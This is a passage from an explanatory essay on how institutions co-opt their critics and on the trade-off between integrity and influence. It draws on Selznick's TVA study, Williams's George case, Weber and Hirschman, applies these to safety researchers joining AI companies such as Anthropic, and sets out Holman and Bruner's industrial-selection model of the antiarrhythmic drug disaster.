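# Co-optation of critical researchers by the institutions they oppose, and the trade-off between integrity and influence

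## What co-optation means and the choice critics face

Co-optation is the absorption of critics into an institution, through money, posts or recognition, in a way that reduces the threat they pose to it. The term comes up when powerful institutions deal with people who study their faults, such as when a drug company funds the pharmacologists who test its products or a technology company hires researchers who have warned about its technology. Critics who accept such offers may gain influence, meaning the power to change what the institution does. They may also lose some of their integrity, which here means the freedom and willingness to reach and state conclusions that the institution dislikes. Insiders are critics who work for or with the institution, while outsiders are critics who take neither its money nor its posts.

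In her memoir *A Fighting Chance*, Elizabeth Warren (2014) recalls Larry Summers describing this choice to her over dinner in the spring of 2009. Warren was then a Harvard law professor and chaired the panel that oversaw the bank bailout for Congress. Summers was director of the National Economic Council and an adviser to President Obama. After they had argued about the bailout, deregulation and the foreclosure crisis, and discussed her idea for a new consumer finance agency, he offered her some friendly advice. He said she could be an outsider and say whatever she wanted, but people on the inside wouldn't listen to her. Or she could be an insider, with access to powerful people and a chance to press her ideas on them, as long as she followed the one rule insiders never break: "They don't criticize other insiders."

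Only Warren has described the dinner on the record. PeaceWorker's *From Outside or Inside, the Deck Looks Stacked* reports that Summers's spokeswoman did not respond to a request for comment, and places the dinner after the panel's third report. That report had concluded that taxpayers stood to lose more on the bailout than the Treasury had let on, so Summers was advising a critic who had just embarrassed the administration. Warren told the story again in a television interview with Bill Moyers, *Elizabeth Warren on Why “I’ll Never Be an Insider”*, and gave the rule as her reason for remaining an outsider.

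The advice is narrower than it first sounds. It bars criticism of other insiders and leaves room for argument behind closed doors, and what it promises in return is a hearing. A hearing isn't yet influence; officials can listen to a critic for years and carry on as before. Warren's own career also fits the two boxes badly. Congress did create her consumer agency, and in the Moyers interview she credited people well outside government, who had organised petitions, written opinion pieces and built coalitions. But she had also pitched the idea to Summers over dinner, and by the time of the interview she was a senator. (Moyers pointed out that some of the agency's staff were already leaving to represent the industry they had regulated. Her complaint was that everyone now expects them to.)

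### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The standard definition of co-optation comes from the American sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes it as "the process of absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to head off threats to its stability or survival. This definition doesn't require bad faith, and it applies even if the newcomers give nothing up or the manoeuvre fails.

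Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation shares the appearance of power or its burdens. Outsiders get seats, titles and administrative chores, but the same people make the decisions as before. According to Betz, leaders do this when they need the public to accept their authority or need an orderly way to reach the public. In informal co-optation, leaders yield real power to a group strong enough to harm them. They seldom announce this, because a public agency would damage its standing by admitting that it let a private interest shape its policy.

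The TVA gave him examples of both. Congress set up the agency in 1933 to build dams, control floods, generate electricity and make fertiliser in a poor river basin that reached into seven southern states. Private power companies fought it, and it needed allies in the valley. Its leaders adopted a doctrine they called "grass roots", which meant working through the valley's existing institutions instead of running everything from Washington. Selznick observed, in a passage Betz quotes, that this meant adapting to the bodies "which have the power to smooth or block its way". It was then convenient to treat those bodies as if they were the people.

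The key organisations in farming were the land-grant colleges (state institutions that Congress had endowed to teach agriculture and other subjects) and their extension services, whose agents advised farmers in each county. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* profiles David Lilienthal, one of the TVA's three directors, who ran the power side. Another director, Harcourt Morgan, a university president and former dean of agriculture, took the farm side. Under Morgan, the TVA let the colleges run much of its fertiliser programme. County agents organised the farms that demonstrated the new fertilisers, and the TVA helped pay for the staff.

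The colleges had a powerful ally in the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that *Democratic Planning in Agricultural Policy* (Gilbert, 1996) places among the groups of "larger, wealthier farmers". Gilbert's history suggests that the TVA had good reason to be afraid. When the Department of Agriculture built its own planning programme, the Farm Bureau and similar groups saw a threat to their control over farm policy, and by mid-1942 Congress had cut off the programme's funding.

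The TVA had set out to win over a possible opponent, but Selznick's book is famous for showing how the colleges' people then changed the TVA. Its agricultural department defended the colleges' interests from the inside, and the effects went well beyond fertiliser. The TVA sided with the colleges against two other agencies of Roosevelt's New Deal: the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor tenants and sharecroppers, and the Soil Conservation Service, which favoured local soil conservation districts that the TVA did not promote. Early plans had called for a protective belt of public land around the new reservoirs, but the agriculturalists disliked public ownership of farmland, and the TVA cut back its purchases. Selznick saw this as a kind of bargain, in which the agency made concessions on land and farming and kept the support it needed for dams and electricity.

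The co-optation of ordinary farmers, meanwhile, was formal. They joined county associations that helped hand out fertiliser and keep the programme running, but they had little say over its policy.

Selznick was one observer studying one agency, which may limit how much his case can support. Later scholars have also retold the story with different emphases. Atif Ansar, in an abstract reproduced in Legal History Blog's *Ansar on a Neglected Classic* (2017), reads it as a story of ideals thwarted by political pressure and draws from it a general theory of how large projects lose sight of their goals. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the agency's early years, puts conflict and "ruthless domination" at the centre, which leaves less room for the picture of an organisation adjusting to its surroundings. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) is closer to how most people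 now use the word, treating co-optation as a "pernicious method" by which leaders invite others to share power while working to keep it entrenched. That describes formal co-optation well but fits the colleges poorly, since they gained a good deal of real power.

The difference matters for researchers because they rarely have the Farm Bureau's power. A sociologist or computer scientist can't get Congress to cut off an agency's money. Such critics can usually withhold their approval, though, and an institution that wants it has reason to offer formal co-optation, in the form of a seat and a title. Some researchers do have real bargaining power, for instance when a company badly needs their scarce skill and they might leave together. They could get something more like the colleges' bargain.

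Selznick also studied absorption from the smaller group's side. His later book *The Organizational Weapon* deals with Communist cadres who entered trade unions and other larger groups to steer them. In Betz's summary, the party faced a constant dilemma because it had no influence if it kept its members apart. But if it sent them into other organisations, they might come to put those organisations' interests first, and the party might be absorbed. It responded by heavily indoctrinating its members and controlling their time. Critical researchers do not have these safeguards, and should not want them, so those who join an institution they oppose are much less protected against coming to put its interests first.

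### How institutions draw critics in

Money is the most obvious route to co-optation. A researcher who hopes for another grant can guess which findings would make renewal awkward, even if the funder never mentions it. A job constrains the researcher more, since it comes with a manager and often with a duty of confidentiality or a review before publication. At AI companies, a large part of pay is often equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. Salary ends when people resign, but they can keep their shares, so a former employee who speaks freely may still gain or lose money as the company's reputation changes.

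Each of these arrangements creates a conflict of interest, a situation in which a person's own gain could bias the judgement they owe to others. The term applies whether or not their judgement is actually biased, so even a scrupulous scientist with a company grant has a conflict of interest.

Other routes to co-optation involve no payment. A critic with an advisory seat can see internal papers, and the institution can point to a respected name whether or not anyone takes the advice. A researcher who studies a company's products may also need access to its records, its staff or the products themselves, which the company can refuse. Relying on an institution's permission to see what one is supposed to examine is called access dependence. When the researcher's job is to check the institution on the public's behalf, the most extreme risk is capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve the interests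 of the body it should be watching.

Prestige can tie a whole movement to its sponsors. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) compares the recent campaign for ethics in technology with the twentieth-century human rights movement. It finds that in both cases, institutions appeal to moral ideals to support their claim to legitimacy, while the movements rely on sponsor institutions to stay politically relevant. The argument is a historical analogy and doesn't measure how far either movement softened, but it explains why an institution might sincerely welcome its critics and still benefit from doing so.

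Friendship also makes criticism harder, and it is difficult to declare on a disclosure form. People are more reluctant to attack someone they like, especially when that person has been candid with them. Summers gave Warren his advice at the end of a long and apparently enjoyable dinner, and she credits him with honest debate. Staying outside the institution doesn't remove social pressure, though. Selznick mocked people who feel brave for defying distant enemies while their friends applaud, and added that "conformity is relative to the specific social environment of the individual". An outsider whose friends are all outsiders suffers socially for saying that the company got something right.

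### Telling co-optation from persuasion and success

A critic who joins an institution may criticise it less without having been co-opted. The institution may have fixed the problem, or the critic may have learned that some of the criticism was wrong, since insiders see documents and constraints that outsiders can only guess at. To distinguish these cases from co-optation, it helps to ask whether the critic's position changed without new reasons and whether the institution's conduct changed. "Position" has to include what the critic is willing to say in public, since an opinion kept private does not threaten the institution.

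| Critic's position | The institution changed its conduct | The institution did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Success, or a compromise if the change fell short of the demand | A hearing without influence |
| Changed, with new reasons | Persuasion, perhaps in both directions | Honest persuasion of the critic |
| Changed, without new reasons | A trade of silence for results | Co-optation in the plain sense |

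(William Gamson, a sociologist of protest movements, asked a similar pair of questions about groups: whether their opponents accepted them, and whether they won anything.)

Compromise belongs in the top row because a critic can settle for half of a demand and go on saying that the other half is needed. The case would move to the bottom row if the critic stopped raising the other half and the only explanation was that doing so had become uncomfortable. By the same test, the land-grant colleges in Selznick's story succeeded from their own point of view, because they kept their position and the TVA changed its conduct. The outcome was worse for the tenant farmers whom the Farm Security Administration was trying to help, but the test measures only whether a party got its way, not whether it deserved to.

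Both questions are hard to answer. People who change their minds for bad reasons can generally give good ones, and believe them. One test is whether the new reasons would persuade someone with no stake in the matter, but an insider bound by confidentiality may be unable to state them, and then no one outside can tell persuasion from co-optation. Answering the second question requires guessing what the institution would have done without the critic. A company that adopts a safety rule after hiring a critic might have adopted it anyway because of a lawsuit.

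Timing is also a problem, because an official who keeps quiet now to be effective later can always say that the time to speak hasn't come. James Thomson, who served in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, called this the effectiveness trap. The first question can also miss a change in a field when no individual researcher in it has changed. In a process known as industrial selection, a sponsor funds only researchers who already work in ways that suit it, so each of them can truthfully say that the money didn't change what they wrote.

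### Why the question arises in AI safety

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that pursue aims nobody intended. Some of it is mathematics or philosophy and needs little funding beyond a salary, but much of the rest involves expensive experiments. Testing whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be under observation, for example, may require a great deal of computing power to run the model many thousands of times and train altered copies for comparison. To study how the model arrives at its answers, researchers need its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. The frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), generally keep those models' weights secret. Outsiders can pay to send questions to a released model on the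 company's terms, but they need permission for any access to an unreleased one. Models that anyone may download make some independent research possible, but studying them can't show how a particular company's newest system will behave. Much of the field's money and many of its jobs also come from these companies or from people who own shares in them. The company a safety researcher is studying may therefore also control access to the model, supply the computing power and be the researcher's most likely next employer.

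## Arguments for joining an institution one opposes, and for staying out

### George the chemist

The English philosopher Bernard Williams described a hard case of this choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which he and J.J.C. Smart took opposite sides. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will exist whether or not George accepts. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would advance the research faster. The older man is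 making the offer partly because this other chemist's zeal alarms him.

Utilitarians judge an action by how much well-being it produces, so they would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought they would find this answer obviously right, and that bothered him. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. It then makes no moral difference whether George or his rival does the research, except that the rival would get more of it done.

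Williams objected that this ignores people's relationship to their own actions. Some of a person's aims are tastes, but others are commitments they have built a life around, and opposing chemical weapons could be one of these. If George has to set that commitment aside whenever doing so would have better consequences, then other people's plans decide what he does. He would have to help make weapons he hates because someone else is eager to make them. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the unity of a person's convictions and actions. Integrity in this sense is different from a researcher's freedom and willingness to state unwelcome conclusions. A chemist who believed in the weapons could take the job and keep his integrity in Williams's sense even if a secrecy agreement stopped him from publishing anything.

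According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams's main complaint was about how utilitarians reach their answers, so it is a misreading to treat the story as a simple counterexample that shows utilitarianism is false because it gives George the wrong answer. Williams did write that the utilitarian solution would be wrong for George. He thought it was probably right in a companion case, where a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth himself.

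*Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem* (Venkatesh, 2024) discusses several replies to the objection. Elizabeth Ashford argues that any plausible morality will ask people to put their commitments aside in an emergency, and that a world with so much poverty is full of emergencies. Peter Railton points out that commitments are closely tied to people's sense of self, so a sensible utilitarian won't break one lightly. Venkatesh adds that George's opposition to chemical weapons could affect every vote, march and conversation on the subject for decades. If those actions do good, a utilitarian has to count their loss against taking the job.

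Williams partly answered this by saying that George has already conceded the argument once he is willing to treat his own convictions as one more item in the sum. This reply works well against counting George's distress, but less well against counting decades of lost campaigning, which matters to other people too.

Venkatesh points out in a footnote that George probably wouldn't stay opposed to the weapons. In the laboratory he would hear more arguments in their favour, he would have to give up campaigning against them, and his income would depend on them. He could foresee all this before accepting. The case for hiring George rests entirely on his reluctance, so it fails if the job makes him as zealous as the other candidate.

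### "Someone worse would do it"

The older chemist's reasoning is known as the replaceability argument. It works only if someone else will fill the post, that person would do more harm, and the difference outweighs any harm in joining. Williams stipulates the first two conditions, but real job markets don't guarantee them. If the skill is scarce, a refusal may leave the post empty for months or force the employer to settle for someone less able.

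What makes the other candidate worse also depends on the job. George's rival would do more harm because he would be better at the work, so George helps by working slowly. At an AI company, a less able safety researcher would be worse because they would achieve less. A safety researcher can therefore hope to do good by doing the job well, and may not have to act against their convictions from day to day. They may still help the company, for instance by making its products easier to sell or by attracting recruits who want to work somewhere responsible.

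Another problem with the argument is that every candidate can use it about the next one. Suppose the next chemist also hates the weapons and would also take the job to keep out someone worse. Then George's refusal would do no harm, and if all the candidates reason as he does, the laboratory can hire only people who disapprove of it and still fill every post. To use the argument honestly, a candidate needs to know something about the actual replacement. George has a well-informed friend to tell him, but most applicants have to guess.

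### Conviction and responsibility

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich published in 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber described the conflict between keeping one's hands clean and getting results. Under an ethic of conviction, people do what their principles demand and don't hold themselves responsible for the results. Under an ethic of responsibility, they answer for the foreseeable results of what they do, and also of standing aside. Weber said that a politician must resist evil by force, "or else you are responsible for the evil winning out". This is close to negative responsibility, but Weber did not demand it of everyone. He respected the absolute ethic of the Sermon on the Mount in someone who lived by it completely.

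Weber's example of the harm done by staying out was the Social Democratic Party, which had refused to compromise its principles by taking part in Germany's existing political order. He held that this refusal, together with a similar one by another party, had made parliamentary government impossible, and the country's professional politicians had neither power nor responsibility.

Weber had warnings for those who join, too. He thought vanity tempts politicians to chase the "glamorous semblance of power" rather than actual power, and a seat on an advisory board that decides nothing offers only the semblance. He considered vanity fairly harmless in scholars because it rarely disturbs their science, but that reasoning doesn't cover a scholar who takes a post for the sake of influence. He also observed that political action regularly has results quite unlike its original purpose. This is a problem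 for an ethic of responsibility, since a critic who joins because of a forecast may be badly wrong about it. Near the end of the lecture he described the two ethics as complementary, and admired the responsible politician who at some point says that he can go no further.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways that members or customers respond to an organisation in decline. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps them from leaving at the first disappointment and gives them a reason to fight for improvement.

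Exit can weaken voice. When the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their most effective critics, and officials may welcome that. Similarly, if the most worried researchers resign from an AI company, as some have, those who remain may object less. But the possibility of exit makes voice stronger, because managers have reason to listen to people who could still leave and whose departure would hurt.

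Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* expresses this idea with game theory. In his model, leaders can prevent a costly exit by choosing a different policy. Voice is also costly, but it gives members a share of the surplus from avoiding the exit. In an invented example, losing a research team would cost a company 100, and the smallest policy change that would keep the team costs 60. The company gains 40 by keeping the team, and researchers with a voice can bargain for part of that. If losing the team would cost only 50, the company does better to let it go. If the researchers can't leave, there is no exit to prevent and so no surplus to bargain over.

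In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa argues that people who can't easily leave have more reason to act collectively and make themselves heard. He disputes the conclusion some scholars have drawn that power comes only from being able to leave easily. An AI researcher who would lose shares by leaving, or whose skills only a few companies need, can't threaten much alone but has good reason to organise with colleagues.

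Hirschman's argument is hard to combine with the argument from replaceability. Researchers who took a job because someone about as capable would otherwise have had it can't expect the company to fear their resignation. George is an extreme case, since the laboratory would get a better chemist if he resigned. Safety researchers can avoid this problem if the company values something about them that a replacement would lack, such as a reputation for independence. But in that case, they gave the company something by joining that the next candidate could not have provided.

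A threat to leave also has to be believable. Someone who needs the salary, or who has found a good reason to stay after every previous disappointment, doesn't worry management much. It helps if researchers decide in advance which company decision would make them resign, and tell somebody.

### A worked example

Whether joining gives a critic more influence than staying out can depend on how quickly an insider's influence fades, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an insider changes 0.04 important decisions a year, or one every twenty-five years, and an outsider changes 0.03. Over five years the insider changes 0.20 decisions and the outsider 0.15, so joining looks better. Now suppose the insider's influence fades by 20% a year, perhaps because colleagues get used to the objections or the insider gets used to the company. The insider's total falls to 0.04 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 +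 0.512 + 0.4096), or about 0.13, so staying out looks better.

| Assumption | Insider's five-year total | Outsider's five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fades | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Insider fades by 20% a year | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Insider fades by 20% a year, outsider by 10% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Neither fades, but the person who would otherwise have had the insider's job would have changed 0.02 a year | 0.10 | 0.15 |

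If only the insider fades, a rate of about 14% a year is enough to make the two equal. At 20%, the insider is still ahead after three years but falls behind in the fourth. The best plan on these figures would be to join for two years and spend the other three outside, for a total of 0.16. This assumes that former insiders can criticise as freely and credibly as anyone else, which confidentiality agreements and shares they still hold may prevent.

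Nobody has measured how often insiders or outsiders change a company's decisions, how quickly either group's influence fades, or what their replacements would have done. The sum also treats all decisions as equally important and leaves out any harm the insider does by strengthening the company. Two sensible people could fill in the table differently and reach opposite conclusions, and neither could prove the other wrong.

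### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Joe Carlsmith explained in unusual detail why he was leaving a large funder of AI safety research for an AI company. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of advanced AI. At Anthropic, he would help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the written specification of how Claude should behave. He wasn't sure he was making the right decision, and he went through the main objections to people like him working at AI companies.

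He began with the objection that Anthropic does more harm than good, by intensifying the race to build powerful AI and by building dangerous systems itself. Carlsmith thought the company was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. A frontier company can study alarming behaviour in its own models, publish the evidence, set an example for the industry and argue for regulation. When he imagined the industry without Anthropic, he felt worse about it. (He added in a footnote that one must also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.)

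He also denied that this question settles the matter. He wrote that new employees should, by default, expect to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, so at a harmful institution they should expect to do harm. But he thought a particular job could do enough good to outweigh this. His evidence was mostly his intuition about safety researchers he knew, at Anthropic and at places he considered worse. The general point is sound, but intuitions about people one knows and respects are weak support for it.

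Another objection is that the most important task is to restrain AI development, if necessary by halting it worldwide, and that people can do this better from outside because companies will resist. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but replied that someone also has to work out how to make the systems safe, which is what a pause would buy time to do, and that companies can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger. However, he was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic supporting restraint at crippling cost to its business. This is a large exception because effective restraint would probably be very expensive for a company whose business is building frontier models.

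Carlsmith had less to say against the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers. This concentration could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the field exposed if it goes wrong. He called this a real concern, said this particular job was better for him at Anthropic, and otherwise accepted that he was adding to the problem. One more person makes little difference to the concentration, so each researcher can reasonably decide to join even if the combined effect is harmful.

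He had negotiated terms on freedom of speech. Anthropic would have to approve public writing about his work there, but he could write freely on everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would keep the communications staff informally updated. He still expected some informal pressure, and said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. This is his most concrete answer, because it gives him a test to apply. Outsiders can't apply it, since they won't see what he decides not to write. The approval rule also covers the subject he will know most about.

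The company might also change what Carlsmith believes. He planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, but he refused to rule out learning something that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views. That seems right, because a person who could never be persuaded would have little to learn from the job. Carlsmith had also published his main views on AI before joining, so other people can compare them with what he writes later and ask whether his reasons explain any change.

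Finally, Carlsmith's joining might suggest that he endorsed Anthropic more than he did. He felt better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, but he gave a double-digit probability that the technology they were building would destroy humanity's entire future. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow Anthropic or its rivals to try. Anyone who reads the essay will understand how limited his endorsement is, but many people will hear only that someone well known for worrying about AI now works at an AI company. Williams had dismissed the effect of George's example on others because George was too obscure for it to matter, a reason that does not apply to Carlsmith.

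### The argument over equity

Some of the sharpest questions from readers were about equity. Adam Scholl asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares. He argued that someone whose job was to evaluate Claude's character should make sure they wouldn't lose a huge sum if their evaluation suggested that further training or release was unsafe.

The essay had already mentioned this risk, and its author answered at more length. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. The conflict could bias his judgement, and even if it didn't, what was best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. But the amount was too large for him to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about security, freedom in later career choices, and his family. He decided to accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and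 perhaps give it up later.

An Anthropic employee who had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity didn't think shares affected their decisions much, and couldn't recall ever thinking about them when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job seemed to them much stronger sources of bias. Another commenter replied that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence of its absence. Psychologists can test for such an influence with experiments on payment and judgement. Even if friends do bias people more than shares, that is a reason to guard against both.

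Some commenters thought a shareholder might argue for caution more persuasively inside a company, since they could tell colleagues that they stood to lose money too. The public is less likely to be persuaded, because many people already suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise the power of their products. Carlsmith also raised the possibility of paying safety staff the same total amount in cash, which would remove their stake in the share price without making safety jobs worse paid than other research. This seems better than asking individuals to give up equity one at a time.

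*All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies* includes an earlier exchange on the same subject with Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten or so people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky discussed the couple's Anthropic shares in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, about a job he took before joining Anthropic himself. He wrote that the decision about the shares was his wife's and that they carried important voting rights. He added that selling them wouldn't make him impartial, because he would still be married to Anthropic's president.

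### Karnofsky's case for working at an AI company

By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, and he defended joining the company in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He disagreed with the many people who think it is wrong to join the AI race because they see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to do so alone, so anyone who races is part of the problem. He thinks many of those building AI don't believe in the risks, or don't care, and that they would not slow down if others did and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew.

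He also considered what would happen if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expected AI progress to slow slightly because the field would lose some talented people, but others would take over the investment and much of the hiring. All else being equal, he would like slower progress, but he thought this slowdown would not be worth the loss of safety-minded people. This applies the replaceability argument to a whole movement, though only in part, since he admits that withdrawal would have some effect, the size of which is his guess.

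A commenter in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a discussion thread critical of Anthropic, challenged the replaceability argument by asking what difference it makes which company's AI kills everyone. Being replaceable is a defence only if Anthropic's systems would be significantly safer than a rival's.

Karnofsky told Wiblin that an AI company at the frontier can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. It can also attract recruits by being responsible, which puts pressure on rivals to behave better, and tell the public how powerful models behave in practice. A few years earlier, he hadn't known whether a company could compete and put safety first. By the time they spoke, he believed Anthropic was doing both, though he warned that this might not last.

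His model for cheap measures came from farm animal welfare, where Open Philanthropy had funded campaigns for cage-free eggs. Campaigners got many food companies to promise changes that cost little, and he estimated that perhaps half or more of the pledges had been kept. The analogy supports his claim that companies will adopt cheap improvements, but the campaigners were outsiders, and the companies gave in because protests were bad publicity. He wants insiders to supply the equivalent of the cage-free standard, a practical measure that others can then demand. He also said that reaching a really low level of risk would require government policy.

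### The strongest case against joining

In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, Greg Colbourn collected quotations from it and said that it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith had tied himself in knots. Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections and answers differently, which is fair. Colbourn's better criticism was that Carlsmith had compared joining Anthropic with not joining it, but left out the option of actively opposing it. He thought Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator, working for an international treaty to rein in all the companies.

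People who argue for staying out can accept most of what Karnofsky says about rivals. If the other companies won't slow down voluntarily, governments have to make them, and governments need advice from experts who have nothing to gain. Each respected researcher who joins a company leaves one fewer such expert. Insiders may well win cheap safety measures, but the most important decisions, such as abandoning a profitable model, are expensive. The company has the most reason to resist these decisions, and employees with shares have the most to lose by pressing for them.

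Carlsmith accepted that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would. Michael Dickens asked in the comments what conditions would make that the right choice, and the essay doesn't give any. Karnofsky has said he personally would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his answer would depend on whether stopping would persuade anyone else. This leaves much to insiders' judgement when that judgement is under the most strain.

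The case is weakest in its reliance on governments. If no treaty comes, the safety of these systems will depend heavily on people inside the companies, and it would be better if some of them were worried. But some worried people are better suited to the job than others. Karnofsky told Wiblin that a non-profit's great asset is its neutrality, and that he had none to offer because of his marriage. Carlsmith had more neutrality to give up, as do most of the researchers who might follow him.

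## Models of how funding shifts a field without corrupting anyone

Carlsmith and his readers argued about how a job might affect one person's judgement. A sponsor can also change what a whole field concludes by funding researchers whose methods already suit its interests, a process called industrial selection. So even if researchers can prove they held the same views before a grant, the grant may still have done harm.

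Funding could shift a field even if no researcher changes methods, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. Suppose half of a field uses one method and half another. A sponsor likes the results the first method tends to give, and its money makes users of that method 50% more productive. Users of each method train the next generation in proportion to their output, and everyone keeps the method they learned. The first group's output is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the second group's is 0.5, so the first group trains 0.75 / 1.25, or 60%, of the next generation.

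| Generation | Favoured method | Other method |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| First | 60% | 40% |
| Second | 69% | 31% |
| Third | 77% | 23% |

The ratio between the groups grows by half each generation, so the favoured method passes 90% in the sixth. If the sponsor stopped paying after the third generation, the share would stay at 77%, because both groups would then train successors at the same rate. The funding would have no effect if nobody used the sponsor's preferred method to begin with.

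### The antiarrhythmic drugs

The term "industrial selection" comes from Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), whose main example is drugs that suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. Arrhythmias precede most heart attacks, so some cardiologists reasoned that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. The Harvard group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether those patients survived.

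Two other researchers, Morganroth and Winkle, were more enthusiastic, and judged the drugs by whether they suppressed arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats). Such a study took days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more. Drug companies looking for academic partners chose Morganroth and Winkle. The companies convened a conference on how the American drug regulator should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended, but none gave the talks on how to measure whether a drug worked. Arrhythmia suppression gradually became the standard measure, even among researchers with no industry money.

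The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial finally compared the drugs with a placebo in patients who had already had a heart attack. According to Journal Watch's summary of the final results for two of the drugs, 63 of 755 patients taking them (8.3%) died within about ten months on average, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. Doctors had been prescribing the drugs widely, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that these drugs caused tens, if not hundreds, of thousands of deaths.

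In 1986, Morganroth recommended much the same methods as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry. Many industry-funded researchers also helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs, which is hard to explain if the companies had corrupted them. Winkle's case is less clear. When he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The cancellations were a form of selection, but they could also have warned his colleagues what would happen if they did the same. Holman and Bruner accept that the researchers had conflicts of interest but deny that these were the main cause of the disaster. The history alone can't settle this, so they built a model in which money has no effect on anyone's judgement.

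### How the model works

Holman and Bruner adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which a network of scientists tries to find out which of two actions works better. In their version, 20 scientists choose between giving patients a drug and withholding it. Withholding the drug succeeds 50% of the time and giving it succeeds 45% of the time, but the scientists don't know this. In each round, every scientist tries the option they think is better and counts the successes. They then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

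The scientists measure success in different ways. To represent this, the simulation gives each scientist a success rate for the drug, drawn from a bell curve centred on 45%, and one for withholding it, drawn from a curve centred on 50%. Someone who counts a steadier heartbeat as a success might record the drug working 52% of the time. Wider curves represent a field with more diverse methods.

Scientists also differ in productivity, starting at between 50 and 100 trials a round. In each round there is a 2% chance that one of them leaves. The replacement arrives with random beliefs and random productivity, but copies the methods of an existing scientist. If *E* stands for the number of trials a scientist runs, the chance of copying scientist *k* is

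*E*ₖ / (the sum of *E* over all the scientists available to copy).

A scientist who runs 150 trials is therefore twice as likely to pass on their methods as one who runs 75.

The sponsor funds everyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above a threshold, which is 48% in the main simulations. Its money adds either 20 or 100 trials a round, which for a scientist who runs 75 trials either increases the total by about a quarter or more than doubles it. The extra trials immediately give colleagues more drug-friendly data and, over time, bring in more newcomers who use drug-friendly methods.

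Diversity of methods was harmful even without a sponsor. At moderate levels of diversity, many simulations ended with every scientist wrongly choosing the drug, because enough of them had started by chance with methods biased in its favor. Funding made the right answer even rarer, and the effect grew with the amount of funding. When all the scientists used equally accurate methods, the sponsor had no reason to fund one over another, so industrial selection did not occur.

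Rubin, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, treats the model as a counterexample to the common belief that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. That seems right, because the model shows that a field can go wrong even when no researcher has been corrupted, and that rules aimed at individual integrity could miss the problem. It doesn't measure how much of the funding effect in real studies arises this way.

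### When public money makes the bias worse

An obvious remedy is to add a funder with no stake in the result. Holman and Bruner modeled this with a public agency that funds any scientist running more than 75 trials a round. Under the policy they called meritocratic, the agency counts all of a scientist's trials toward that threshold, including those the sponsor paid for. Under a selective policy, it leaves out the sponsor's trials.

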